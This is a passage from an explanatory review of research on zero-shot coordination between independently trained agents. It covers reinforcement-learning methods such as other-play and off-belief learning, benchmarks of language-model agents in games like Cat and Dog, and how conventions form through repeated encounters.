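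Developers can repeat the procedure with π₁ in place of π₀. A level-2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level-1 player, who gives useful hints and takes good opportunities. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to make it. Agents at this level again read more into a move than its literal content, but separate developers can derive the same interpretation.

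In Hanabi, level-1 agents averaged 20.92 points with themselves and 20.85 with agents from other runs, so a pair can score almost 21 without any conventions. Level-4 agents scored 24.10 with themselves and 23.76 with agents from other runs. Other-play agents with the same type of network did about as well as level-4 agents when paired with themselves, but scored 21.77 with agents from other runs.

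Off-belief learning is guaranteed to produce a single answer only when players take turns. In a game with one simultaneous move, it is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest treating simultaneous moves as if one player moved first and the other couldn't see the move, but the result may depend on who goes first. This approach also wouldn't solve the lever game. The second player would assume that the first had pulled a lever at random, and would pick at random from the nine that pay 1. The first player's best reply would be to do the same, and they would earn 0.11 on average, compared with 0.9 under other-play.

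### Symmetries that nobody has listed

Unlike other-play, off-belief learning does not require a list of the game's symmetries. A developer can easily see that Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, but few real tasks come with such a list, and searching a large task for symmetries may take too much computation.

*Expected Return Symmetries* proposes learning relabellings that turn one optimal policy into another equally good one, even if they change the game in some other way. Suppose two agents earn 1 point for matching on either of two actions, but one action gives the point immediately and the other gives it a step later. Swapping the actions changes the timing of the reward, so it is not a symmetry in the strict sense. But agents trained separately could settle on different actions, since the total reward is the same. In the experiments, other-play with the learned relabellings produced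 better cross-play than other-play with the strict symmetries.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) presents a simpler method that also needs no list. Many training methods give agents a small bonus for acting unpredictably, so that they keep trying new actions. Forkel and colleagues made this bonus much larger than usual. After training, they had each agent always take its policy's most probable action. One of their examples is the following game, in which both players receive the amount shown.

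| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Agents trained in ordinary self-play settle on A or B. They score 2 with their training partner but average 0 across a large population. A large enough bonus makes agents play A and B equally often. Against such a partner, playing A or B scores less than 1 on average, while playing C always scores 1. C therefore becomes the most likely action, and agents that always choose it score 1 with any partner trained the same way.

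Forkel and colleagues proved that in any game of this general type, a large enough bonus leads every training run to the same policy, which respects all the game's symmetries. The proof covers an idealised form of training, but in Hanabi the method also achieved better cross-play between seeds than any method reported up to then, including the specialised ones. However, in Yokai, another cooperative game, a bonus large enough to make all the runs agree produced very poor play.

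### Training for variety

Another approach is to accept that partners will have arbitrary habits and train an agent to adapt to them. In population-based training, a developer trains a varied group of partners, then trains an agent to work with all of them. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) varied the task instead, training agents in self-play in a different setting each time.

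Jha and colleagues first used a game in which two agents on a grid earn a reward for reaching different green squares. In ordinary self-play, one agent learns to always go up and the other to always go down, so agents from separate runs may head for the same square. An agent trained with many partners can learn to go wherever the other doesn't, but it may fail if the squares are moved. Jha and colleagues trained their agents with randomly placed squares and starting positions. With new partners on a layout they had never seen, these agents scored 0.931, compared with 0.955 for an agent that responded perfectly.

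The researchers then turned to Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen to prepare and deliver soup. Earlier researchers had usually trained agents on one of five standard kitchens. Jha and colleagues wrote a program that could generate about 10¹⁷ other kitchens and left the five standard kitchens out of training. Their agents did better in cross-play on the standard kitchens than agents trained on each one. On 100 new kitchens, agents trained with two leading single-kitchen methods scored zero.

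In a test with 80 people, one of those methods, E3T, scored higher than Jha and colleagues' agents in kitchens that only E3T had trained in. But people found the other agents, which had trained on many different kitchens, less frustrating and better at adapting, and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that these agents had learned a general norm of keeping out of the other cook's way. Adapting could also lower scores, because an agent that adapts to a person with a poor plan will help carry it out.

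However, Overcooked may not be a good test of conventions. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) found in *OvercookedV2* that agents in the original game fail with new partners mostly because the partners lead them into situations they never met in training. An agent can fail this way without holding a different convention from its partner's, and practice in many kitchens is a natural way to fix the problem. The success of varied training in Overcooked is therefore only weak evidence that it would help two agents choose between equally good report formats. They also designed a new version of the game in which broad experience isn't enough and some tasks require the agents to work out a shared code as they play.

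Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* that training with varied partners often fails to prepare agents for unfamiliar ones. They block off some game situations during training, which creates many virtual versions of the game and exposes the agent to partners that play imperfectly. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes an agent that identifies a partner's type and chooses a response prepared for it. This improved scores in Overcooked, but the agent may respond wrongly if it treats two different strategies as one type.

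### When no asymmetry is left

Some games have no odd lever and no useful history. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, October 2026) studies one in which two agents must pick the same card out of five. Each agent sees the colours and positions in its own random order. The agents can point at cards for seven steps before each makes a private choice. Agents trained with other-play matched no more often than chance, one time in five, and the large bonus for unpredictability didn't help.

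Benintendi and colleagues' method, MATE, lets agents use each other's attention as a signal. People often show which object they have in mind by looking at it. A neural network's attention map, a grid of numbers showing how much weight it gives each part of an image, can provide similar information. Each agent receives its partner's map from the previous step and is rewarded during training for attending to the objects its partner will attend to next. Agents from separate training runs gradually focused on the same card and chose it 82 per cent of the time.

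All the parts of the method were necessary. Without the relabelling from other-play, agents matched perfectly with their training partners but only at chance level with others. Cross-play performance also fell to chance level when the agents couldn't see each other's maps, or when training did not tie their attention to objects.

The signal is useful because chance can break a symmetry once both agents see the result. A simple rule could do better still if the agents could see each other pointing. They would first point at random. If they chose different cards, each would keep choosing at random between those two until they agreed. If both agents used this rule, they would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time.

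MATE only loosely fits the idea of coordinating without communicating, since each agent passes part of its internal state to the other at every step. To use it, rival developers would have to agree to share their agents' attention maps in a common format. All the partners in the tests used the same network design and differed only in their random seeds. MATE had the highest cross-play score in OvercookedV2, at 132 points, but the unpredictability bonus scored 125, and the difference was well within the margin of error.

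The OvercookedV2 results also show how easily a developer can miss a symmetry. Gessler and colleagues reported a score of 47 points for their version of other-play, and Benintendi and colleagues later reported 117 for theirs. They attribute the gain to centring each agent's view on that agent, because agents that saw a fixed map of the kitchen developed conventions tied to particular positions.

### Partners who follow a different rule

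A learning rule is itself a convention, because it works only if other developers use it too. In the lever game, an other-play agent scores nothing with a self-play agent, because the other-play agent always pulls the odd lever and the self-play agent never does. If a fraction p of possible partners use other-play, an other-play agent scores 0.9p on average and a self-play agent scores (1 − p)/9. A developer therefore does better with other-play only if p is above 11 per cent.

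Hu and colleagues' 2021 paper reports how Hanabi agents did with partners that had learned differently.

| Partner | Other-play agent | Level-4 off-belief agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent from another run of the same method | 21.77 | 23.76 |
| Agent that relies on number hints | 22.81 | 14.46 |
| Agent that relies on colour hints | 4.05 | 21.78 |
| Agent trained to imitate people | 8.55 | 16.76 |

The other-play agents had all come to rely on number hints, so they did well with the partner that relied on number hints, which was one of their own group, but could barely play with one that relied on colours. The off-belief agents coped with a wider range of partners but still lost about nine points when their partner relied on number hints. Hu and colleagues note that people, unlike their agents, can adapt to each other and introduce new conventions during a game. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues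 (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, still describe coordination with people as an open problem. They released 3,079 human games of Hanabi for researchers to train on and built imitations of human players as test partners.

Another assumption is that both developers train on exactly the same game and that this is common knowledge. *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* (2024) points out that this rarely holds outside the laboratory. Two firms might describe the same task slightly differently, so that a lever is worth 0.9 in one description and 1 in the other. The paper proposes training agents on many games while showing them only inaccurate versions of each, but the developers must then share an understanding of how large the inaccuracies are likely to be.

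Other-play also ignores names that could help players coordinate. If both players could see numbers on the levers, they might both pull lever 1 and earn the full point. Language models can use such clues. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in a game much like the one with the lamp, Grok 4.1 Fast paired the first signal with the first lever because the instructions listed them in that order.

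## How language-model agents deal with an unknown partner

Language models can play a game they have never trained on by reading the rules. They can also read the names of the options and reason in writing about what a partner is likely to do. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tests whether these abilities help models from different developers coordinate the first time they play together. It uses nine small games, each meant to isolate one difficulty. Many are adapted from earlier work on reinforcement learning.

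The researchers tested two kinds of agent. A text agent plays one role, and on each turn it reads the rules and what has happened so far, then chooses an action. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a program that can play either role. The researchers then paired programs written by different models, with one playing each role. They told the agents that their partners would be independent and that they should aim for a high score with them. They also warned the code agents that incompatible conventions are a common cause of failure.

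### Cat and Dog

The study's main example is Cat and Dog, its name for the lamp game from the work on off-belief learning. Alice mainly chooses between using the lamp to signal the animal to Bob and removing the wall between them, which guarantees a payoff of 5.

Let q be the probability that Bob reads the lamp as Alice means it. If he always guesses, gaining 10 when he is right and losing 10 when he is wrong, signalling is worth

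10q − 10(1 − q) = 20q − 10,

which is more than 5 only if q exceeds 0.75. Without a shared code, q is one half and signalling is worth 0 on average. Bob needs much less confidence than Alice, because guessing beats the 0.5 he gets for declining as soon as he is more than 52.5 per cent sure what the lamp means.

Most text agents signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other". It wrote that removing the wall would earn a safe 5 points, but that 10 was much better, and that a lit lamp would usually stand for the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that a lit lamp naturally meant a dog because lighting it was like giving a warning. It did not mention the option of declining to guess, and the pair lost 10 points.

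Gemini 3 Pro used the same code consistently, so it coordinated well with itself. Several other models had no code. When the researchers put each model in the same position 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently lit the lamp, whether the animal was a cat or a dog. This is probably because a model sees only one animal per game and lights the lamp to announce it, whichever it is. Bob learns nothing from this signal, so he guesses right half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 points over 100 games with itself and lost points in 53 of them.

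Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played best. They nearly always removed the wall as Alice, and declined to guess as Bob if they saw only the lamp. Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which is from the same family as Qwen3-14B and about 70 times its size, did much worse.

### New names, another language and a copy

The researchers then changed the wording of the game without changing its payoffs. When the signals became a red light and a blue light, the GPT models removed the wall more often, perhaps because neither colour looks like the default. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed the wall less often, and Qwen3-14B more often ended the game for 1 point, especially when the rules were in German. An agent's choice may therefore depend on which language version of a website it reads.

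In another test, each model was told that its partner was an identical instance of itself. Most models played worse, although this information should help a model that has a settled idea of the natural code, because its copy would have the same idea. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent, and instead lit the lamp for either animal. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think saw a dog, they removed the wall about half the time, down from over 95 per cent. As Bob, they also guessed more often. The information made the models more confident of being understood, but it did not give them a consistent code.

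Longer reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 at its low reasoning setting to 0.86 at its high one. The researchers found that more reasoning made the model more likely to imagine a shared convention and assume its partner would follow it. Newer models improved with more reasoning, but by very different amounts. The table shows how often each removed the wall.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
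|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.2 but removed the wall far less often, so more capable models will not necessarily solve the problem. The figures for Claude Opus 5 also show that knowing a partner's model is not enough to predict its choice. The partner's owner may have chosen any of the three settings, and other agents can't see which.

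### Codes hidden in programs

Code agents did even worse. Five models each wrote six programs for Cat and Dog. The table shows the average score when one program played both roles, when two programs by the same model were paired, and when two programs by different models were paired.

| Model | One program | Two programs, same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
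| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |

The middle column is only a rough guide because it rests on three pairs of programs per model, but it shows two ways to fail. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote programs with opposite codes in different runs, which its developer could discover by pairing them. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each kept to one code, so a developer that tested only its own model's programs would see almost perfect scores, even though these two models had the worst results with other developers' programs.

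Most of the programs based their code on the order of the words. Some put cat before dog and on before off, so a lit lamp meant a cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so an unlit lamp meant a cat. Alphabetical order is also unreliable across languages, because cat comes before dog in English, but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

### When names help

An ordering can work well if there is only one obvious way to apply it. In a game called Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the first player holds card 1 or card 2 and can signal which by choosing A or C. Either code scores 10 if both players use it and can score 0 if they don't, while a third choice, B, scores a safe 8. Signalling is worthwhile if the chance that both players use the same code is above 80 per cent. Programs written by different models averaged 9.53 because nearly all paired A with 1 and C with 2. Agents trained with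 other-play can't use the names to pick a code, so they would choose B and score 8.

The original Tiny Hanabi has slightly different payoffs, and only the reverse code, A for 2 and C for 1, always scores 10. The average score for pairs of different models fell to 6.48 in this version. Some programs followed the payoffs and others followed alphabetical order, although either rule would have worked if every program had followed it.

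The researchers built another game to show this conflict clearly. The players must choose the same lever, and they can coordinate on either one that pays 1.01 or one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. The other models switched between the two. As with the extra dollar in the skyscraper experiment, a trivial difference in payoff made an obvious focal point unreliable.

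Text agents did much better in a game about hints, in which one player shows a card from her hand to indicate a card in her partner's. If she has no card like the target, she can show one unlike anything in her partner's hand. The partner may then reason that she would have shown a similar card if she had meant one of the others. In every game of the three simpler types, four models from different developers gave the hint a person would give. In the hardest type, which combined partial similarity with this reasoning by elimination, they gave that hint 94 per cent of the time and won 92 per cent of the games. The models did well here because the right hint follows from how people usually communicate. They acted as if Cat and Dog also had a right answer of this kind, which it does not.

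### Coordination-friendly definitions

The study's remedy is a short statement of principles that every developer gives its agents in advance, called a coordination-friendly definition. The researchers wrote the first one by hand. It tells an agent to reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, and offers two questions for recognising one:

1. Does the action use a signalling code that a different, equivalent code could replace?
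2. Does it assign the players roles that they could just as well swap?

In Cat and Dog, lighting the lamp fails the first question, while removing the wall passes both. With the definition in their instructions, text agents based on Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 scored exactly 5 in every combination. Without it, pairs of different models averaged 2.9. Giving them examples of good play from three other games instead of the definition raised that average from 2.9 to 4.8. But each pair played only five games, and one pair given examples still averaged −1.

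The definition was less useful elsewhere. The table shows how often Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 failed in each of the nine games, before and after receiving the definition. Each model played with a copy of itself, so the figures don't measure how well the two models would work together.

| Game | Task | Grok 4.1 Fast | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal an animal or reveal it | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% |
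| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Play ten rounds of a similar game | 4% → 0% | 16% → 0% |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted | The same, without seeing the signal one sends | 8% → 4% | 14% → 2% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Signal a card when one code is best | 23% → 5% | 10% → 18% |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Signal a card when two codes tie | 21% → 3% | 20% → 13% |
| Matrix Game | Choose a row and a column in a large grid | 34% → 3% | 22% → 16% |
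| Permuted Levers | Match on one of five equal levers over ten rounds | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% |
| Narrow Tunnel | Pass each other at a narrow point | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross a bridge that can't hold both for long | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% |

In Brittle Bridge, the players need to take different roles, with one crossing first while the other holds back. Any choice of who goes first fails the definition's second question, so Grok 4.1 Fast's agents each waited for the other. They failed twice as often as before, but their average score improved from −150 to −16, because waiting loses 1 point a turn and collapsing the bridge loses 1,000. The researchers mention a video of two Waymo cars that got stuck in the same way at a narrow passage, each yielding to the other.

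The definition also discourages agents from building a convention when they have time to. In the ten-round game, a player who always reveals the answer earns 5 a round, or 50 in total. If the sender instead signals from the start and her partner adopts her code after one blind guess, the pair earns 100 if the guess is right and 80 if it is wrong, for an average of 90. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 96 and GPT-5.2 scored 83 without the definition, but both scored exactly 50 with it. The researchers consider this excessive caution better than the failures it replaces, and point out that off-belief learning would have the same fault.

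Code agents benefited less. In Cat and Dog, the definition raised their average score with other models' programs from −0.5 to 4.5. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, it lowered the average from 9.5 to 7.1, below the 8 available from playing safe. The definition rules out using A for 1 and C for 2 because an equivalent code exists, even though nearly every model would otherwise have chosen A for 1 and C for 2.

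### Finding a definition automatically

The researchers also had language models search for a better definition. They began with five candidates and repeated the following steps 20 times:

1. GPT-5.4 edits one of the best definitions so far by adding, removing or rewording a point, or writes a new one.
2. Grok 4.1 Fast writes ten programs for one game, either Cat and Dog or Brittle Bridge, without seeing any definition.
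3. A critic, also a language model, revises each program to comply with the new definition.
4. The programs play each other. If they score no better than they do under the definition that GPT-5.4 started from, the new one is dropped.
5. Otherwise, a larger test with 15 programs covers both games, and the new definition survives unless another does at least as well in both games and better in one.

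The winning instructions are about a third as long as the original ones and don't mention roles. They direct agents to prefer actions that would be reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have, and to avoid actions that work only if the partner guesses one particular unstated reason.

This definition improved Grok 4.1 Fast's play as a text agent more than the handwritten one did, although the search had used only programs. It also modestly improved play between programs by different models. But neither definition raised text agents' scores in a small version of Hanabi with three colours and three numbers. Most failures there came from players wrongly assuming a shared convention, such as that their partner hinted only at cards worth playing.

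All of this still requires rival developers to agree in advance on a definition and put it into their agents. That is less demanding than agreeing on what a lamp means, because one set of principles covers many games that nobody has listed. In Cat and Dog, an agent can benefit from following the definition even if its partner doesn't. An Alice who removes the wall earns 5 with any sensible partner, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so with all four models in the test without a definition. A Bob who follows the definition when Alice doesn't can at least decline to guess. On the bridge, however, an agent that waits still depends on its partner to go.

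### Keeping track of what a partner knows

Common knowledge made people more willing to take a joint risk in the experiment with the butcher and the baker. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models also adjust to what a partner knows. In the Sally-Anne test, a classic psychological test, a child has to predict that Sally will look for an object where she left it, not where Anne has since put it. Models may have seen many versions of that story in training, so the researchers used a coordination game instead.

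In one scenario, the first player is a tailor and the second is a surgeon. Both must choose the same word from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The researchers varied which players knew the other's profession, and always told both players who had this information. The researchers decided beforehand which word sensible players should choose.

| Who knows the partner's profession | Expected word | Reason |
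|---|---|---|
| Both players | stitches | It relates to both professions |
| Only the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon can't aim for a word that suits a tailor |
| Neither player | bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

Fourteen models each played 90 games with a copy of themselves, covering ten scenarios, the three states of knowledge and three sets of instructions. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word one time in 16. When at least one player knew the other's profession, both copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro picked it nearly every time. Most other models did so in less than half of the games when both players knew, and in about 20 to 30 per cent when only one did. The usual mistake when only one knew was for the tailor to choose "fabric" or "stitches", overlooking that the surgeon did not know its partner's profession.

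When neither player knew the other's profession, most models almost never agreed on the neutral word unless instructed to think about what their partner knew. That instruction raised their success rate to only 10 to 30 per cent, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without it. The players tended to choose the word that suited their own profession, as though their partner knew that profession too. In some failed games, a model described both players' knowledge correctly but then chose the wrong word.

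The expected answers are open to question. A surgeon who sees "fabric" and "stitches" on the list might guess, without being told, that the partner is a tailor, and "stitches" would then be a reasonable choice. Rocca and colleagues have not yet tested people, so nobody knows whether people would choose "bicycle". Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and classified the models' reasoning, which may have favoured it. But in the game with one informed player, the tailor's mistake is harder to defend, because the tailor was told that the surgeon doesn't know who its partner is.

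### Shared context that nobody mentions

Two agents may also have read the same material without knowing it. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) studies this with a picture game. A storyteller gives a clue to one of her cards, and the other players try to pick it out from several. She scores only if some but not all of them succeed. The game tests whether a model can recognise and use what it shares with a partner, although the players do communicate through the clues.

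The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 the same stories, which the Gemini 2.5 Flash players did not have. A clue that alludes to one of the stories should be clear to the partner and obscure to the other players. In some games the researchers told the two models that they shared the stories. In others they did not, but the models could have worked it out from their memory of the last three rounds.

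| Model | Knew the stories were shared | Clues alluding to a story | Reasoning that recognised the shared stories | Storyteller's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 96% | 96% | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 83% | 5% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 93% | 91% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | No | 20% | 10% | 1.2 |

Both models used the stories when told about the overlap, but neither often detected it on its own. Gemini 2.5 Pro still did well without being told, since it kept alluding to the stories, apparently because they were in its context. This is coordination by habit, as when two models both name a rose, and it works only if the partner has the same text. GPT-5 did not have this habit, and its score fell by three-quarters.

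These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at noticing what they share. If not, two agents that have read the same published specification may fail to rely on it unless someone tells each one that the other has read it.

### Similarity in place of communication

Copies of a model may have an advantage over strangers, because an agent that knows its partner reasons exactly as it does can predict the partner's choice by examining its own. Philosophers and game theorists call this superrationality. It matters most in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that is sure its copy will make the same choice can consider only those last two outcomes, and so cooperate.

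In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with about 53,000 games. They told 13 models that the other players were running the same model, allowed no messages, and gave each agent a single move. They scored the results on a scale where −1 is the worst possible joint outcome, 0 is the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, and 1 is the best possible joint outcome. In the battle of the sexes with payoffs of 2 and 1, the equilibrium in which both players randomise gives them a combined 4/3 and scores 0, while a match gives them 3 and scores 1.

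The two commercial models did well in two-player games. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four. The other 11 were open-weight models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They usually scored above 0 in games that reward matching, such as the stag hunt, but several scored below −0.5 in games that reward players for making different choices. With two options and equal payoffs, a score below −0.5 means that the copies chose the same option more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random.

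Two players that reason identically from the same information will make the same choice. GPT-5.6 Luna must therefore have found some difference between the players, probably their player numbers. A rule such as "Player 1 takes the first option" would be enough to make their choices differ, but the smaller models failed to use one.

Teams of two or three copies did worse. In a game where two teams gain by making similar choices, Gemma 4 E4B, one of the best open-weight models at team play, scored 0.13 with two options and −0.12 with three. Sinishaw and colleagues left the commercial models out of the team games because of the cost, so these results don't show whether stronger models also do worse in teams.

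Every model in the benchmark was told that it was playing with copies of itself, so there were no games without that information for comparison. The good scores could come from a general tendency to cooperate or to choose the most attractive outcome, without any reasoning about similarity. Cat and Dog included that comparison, and most models did worse when they had the information.

### Four model families and a stag

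Agents from different developers can't count on being similar, and the stag hunt shows how badly they can fail to coordinate. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four models (Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3) play a version in which each earned 10 points if all four hunted the stag. If any hunted a hare, the hare hunters earned 3 and the stag hunters nothing.

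A player should hunt the stag if the chance that all three others will do so is above 30 per cent. If the others decide independently, each must be about 67 per cent likely to join in, since 0.67³ is 0.30. Mixed groups of four models cooperated 0 per cent of the time, and groups with two models from each of two families cooperated 52.2 per cent of the time. When each player could broadcast a single word before choosing, the rates rose to 96.7 per cent for the mixed groups and 100 per cent for the two-family groups.

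The gap between 0 and 52.2 per cent suggests that similar models coordinate more easily, but a single cautious model could also explain it. One such model is enough to ruin every hunt, and a group from four different families is more likely to include one. The published instructions don't tell players which models they are playing with, so in the first round a model has the same information in either kind of group. The models are also old. GPT-4o and o1-preview showed the same pattern, but the newer GPT-5.6 Luna did well in the two-player stag hunt, at least with a copy of itself.

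Talking doesn't always help either. Madmoun and Lahlou also ran a game in which four players put tokens into a common pot. The pot grew by a factor of 1.6, the players shared it equally, and they could then pay to punish each other. Letting players broadcast a word raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent, but lowered average earnings from 184 to 128 tokens, because others exploited and punished players who announced that they would cooperate. When the factor was 4, every player contributed everything and earnings rose slightly. With four players, a factor of 4 returns each contributed token to its owner in full, so nobody gains by holding back. At 1.6, the owner gets back only 0.4 of a token, so players who hold back can take advantage of those who promise to contribute.

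## How conventions form through repeated encounters

Agents that fail to match at a first meeting can use the result at the next one. In a large population, an agent may never meet the same partner twice, and it sees only the outcomes of its own meetings. The population can still settle on a single convention without anyone announcing it.

### The naming game

The simplest model of this process is the naming game, which grew out of the computer scientist Luc Steels's work in 1995 on how machines could develop a shared vocabulary. Each agent keeps a list of names for the same thing, and all the lists start empty. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, give the rules for each meeting:

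1. Chance picks two agents, a speaker and a listener.
2. The speaker sends a name chosen at random from its list. If the list is empty, it makes up a name.
3. If the name is on the listener's list, the meeting succeeds, and both agents delete all their other names.
4. If it isn't, the meeting fails, and the listener adds the name to its list.

Suppose two more firms, Cedar and Elm, join Alder and Birch, and their agents need a name for a certain kind of fault. The table shows each agent's list after each of seven meetings.

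| Meeting | Name sent | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Alder to Birch | stall | stall | stall | (empty) | (empty) |
| 2. Cedar to Elm | hang | stall | stall | hang | hang |
| 3. Alder to Cedar | stall | stall | stall | hang, stall | hang |
| 4. Elm to Birch | hang | stall | stall, hang | hang, stall | hang |
| 5. Birch to Cedar | stall | stall | stall | stall | hang |
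| 6. Alder to Elm | stall | stall | stall | stall | hang, stall |
| 7. Birch to Elm | stall | stall | stall | stall | stall |

The fifth meeting was decisive. Nothing about the names favoured "stall", and Birch's agent, which had both names, was equally likely to send "hang". That would have left three of the four agents with only "hang".

In a large population with two names, let x be the share of agents with only the first name, y the share with only the second, and z the share with both. The first name's lead, x − y, then grows at the rate

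z(x − y).

When one name becomes more common than another, even by chance, its lead tends to grow as long as some agents have both names. Those agents hear the more common name more often, and when they match on it, they drop the other.

Agents settle on a shared name faster when the number of possible names is limited. If agents can invent any name, the total number of meetings needed grows roughly as the population to the power 1.5, so a population 100 times larger needs about ten times as many meetings per agent. With only two names, the number of meetings per agent grows much more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the population.

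### Why mistakes favour some conventions

The naming game has no payoffs, so it can't show whether a population will find the better of two conventions. In 1993 the economist H. Peyton Young studied this question with a model called adaptive play. In each round, randomly chosen players each look at a random sample of recent choices. They usually choose the option with the highest payoff against that sample, but occasionally make a mistake. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob published a similar model in the same year.

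A population that has settled on a convention can leave it only if enough mistakes happen close together. In the earlier stag hunt, with the private log worth 1.5, an agent should use the joint format only if its partner is more than 75 per cent likely to use it too.

Suppose each agent looks at ten recent choices. If everyone has been using the joint format, three mistakes reduce its share of the sample to 70 per cent, and the private log becomes the better choice. If everyone has been using the private log, it takes eight mistakes to make the joint format the better choice. When one choice in 100 is a mistake, the probability of three particular mistakes is one in a million, while the probability of eight is one in 10¹⁶. The population is therefore far more likely to switch away from the joint format than from the private log, and it spends nearly all its time on the private log, although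 everyone would earn more with the joint format.

Young called a convention stochastically stable if the population still follows it for a substantial share of the time as mistakes become extremely rare. In games like this one, that is the risk-dominant convention, which global games also select. It takes more mistakes to leave than the alternative, but it may not have the higher payoff. If the private log's payoff were only 0.5, the joint format would be risk-dominant and also have the higher payoff. If the choice were between JSON and XML with equal payoffs, the population would spend about half its time on each, with long periods between changes.

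In Kandori, Mailath and Rob's model, the number of mistakes needed to switch conventions grows with the population, so a large population may take so long to switch that in practice it keeps whatever convention it reached first.

Neither model requires common knowledge. An agent needs to know its own payoffs and what some others chose recently, but not what its partner believes or even that a convention exists. This supports Binmore's view of conventions that are already in use.

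### Language models that learn from their partners

Populations of language models also form conventions. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) reports experiments with groups of 24 agents, each group made up of copies of one model. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 70-billion-parameter models from three generations of Meta's Llama. At each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each named one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

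Each agent's prompt listed its last five meetings, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt didn't mention a population. It asked the model to predict a player's next choice, without telling the model that it was that player.

Each of the four kinds of population came to agree on one letter, three of them within 15 rounds. Each agent had one or two meetings per round on average. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of 200 agents needed about as many rounds as the smaller ones, and agents choosing from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

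Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, looked for the rule behind such choices, using copies of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the same payoffs. The rule that fitted best was fictitious play, in which an agent assumes that its next partner will choose each letter as often as recent partners did. If b is the share of remembered partners who chose a letter, choosing that letter is worth

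100b − 50(1 − b).

An agent whose last five partners chose Q three times and M twice expects 40 points from Q and 10 from M, so it chooses Q. Agents in adaptive play reason in much the same way. Another rule, in which agents repeat whichever choice has scored best for them, fitted less well.

### Preferences that only groups have

In Flint Ashery and colleagues' experiment, some letters became the convention much more often than others, even though all were worth the same and in theory should have been equally likely to. When agents could use the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, which most of them chose at their first meeting. But some letters also had an advantage in populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 whose agents had no detectable preference at the start.

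To find the source of this bias, the researchers tested Llama 3.1 with only two letters, Q and M. Agents with no memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, not significantly different from an even split. After one meeting, agents nearly always kept their letter if it had matched their partner's and switched if it had not, so the overall split stayed about even. At the third meeting, the share choosing M rose to 56.3 per cent.

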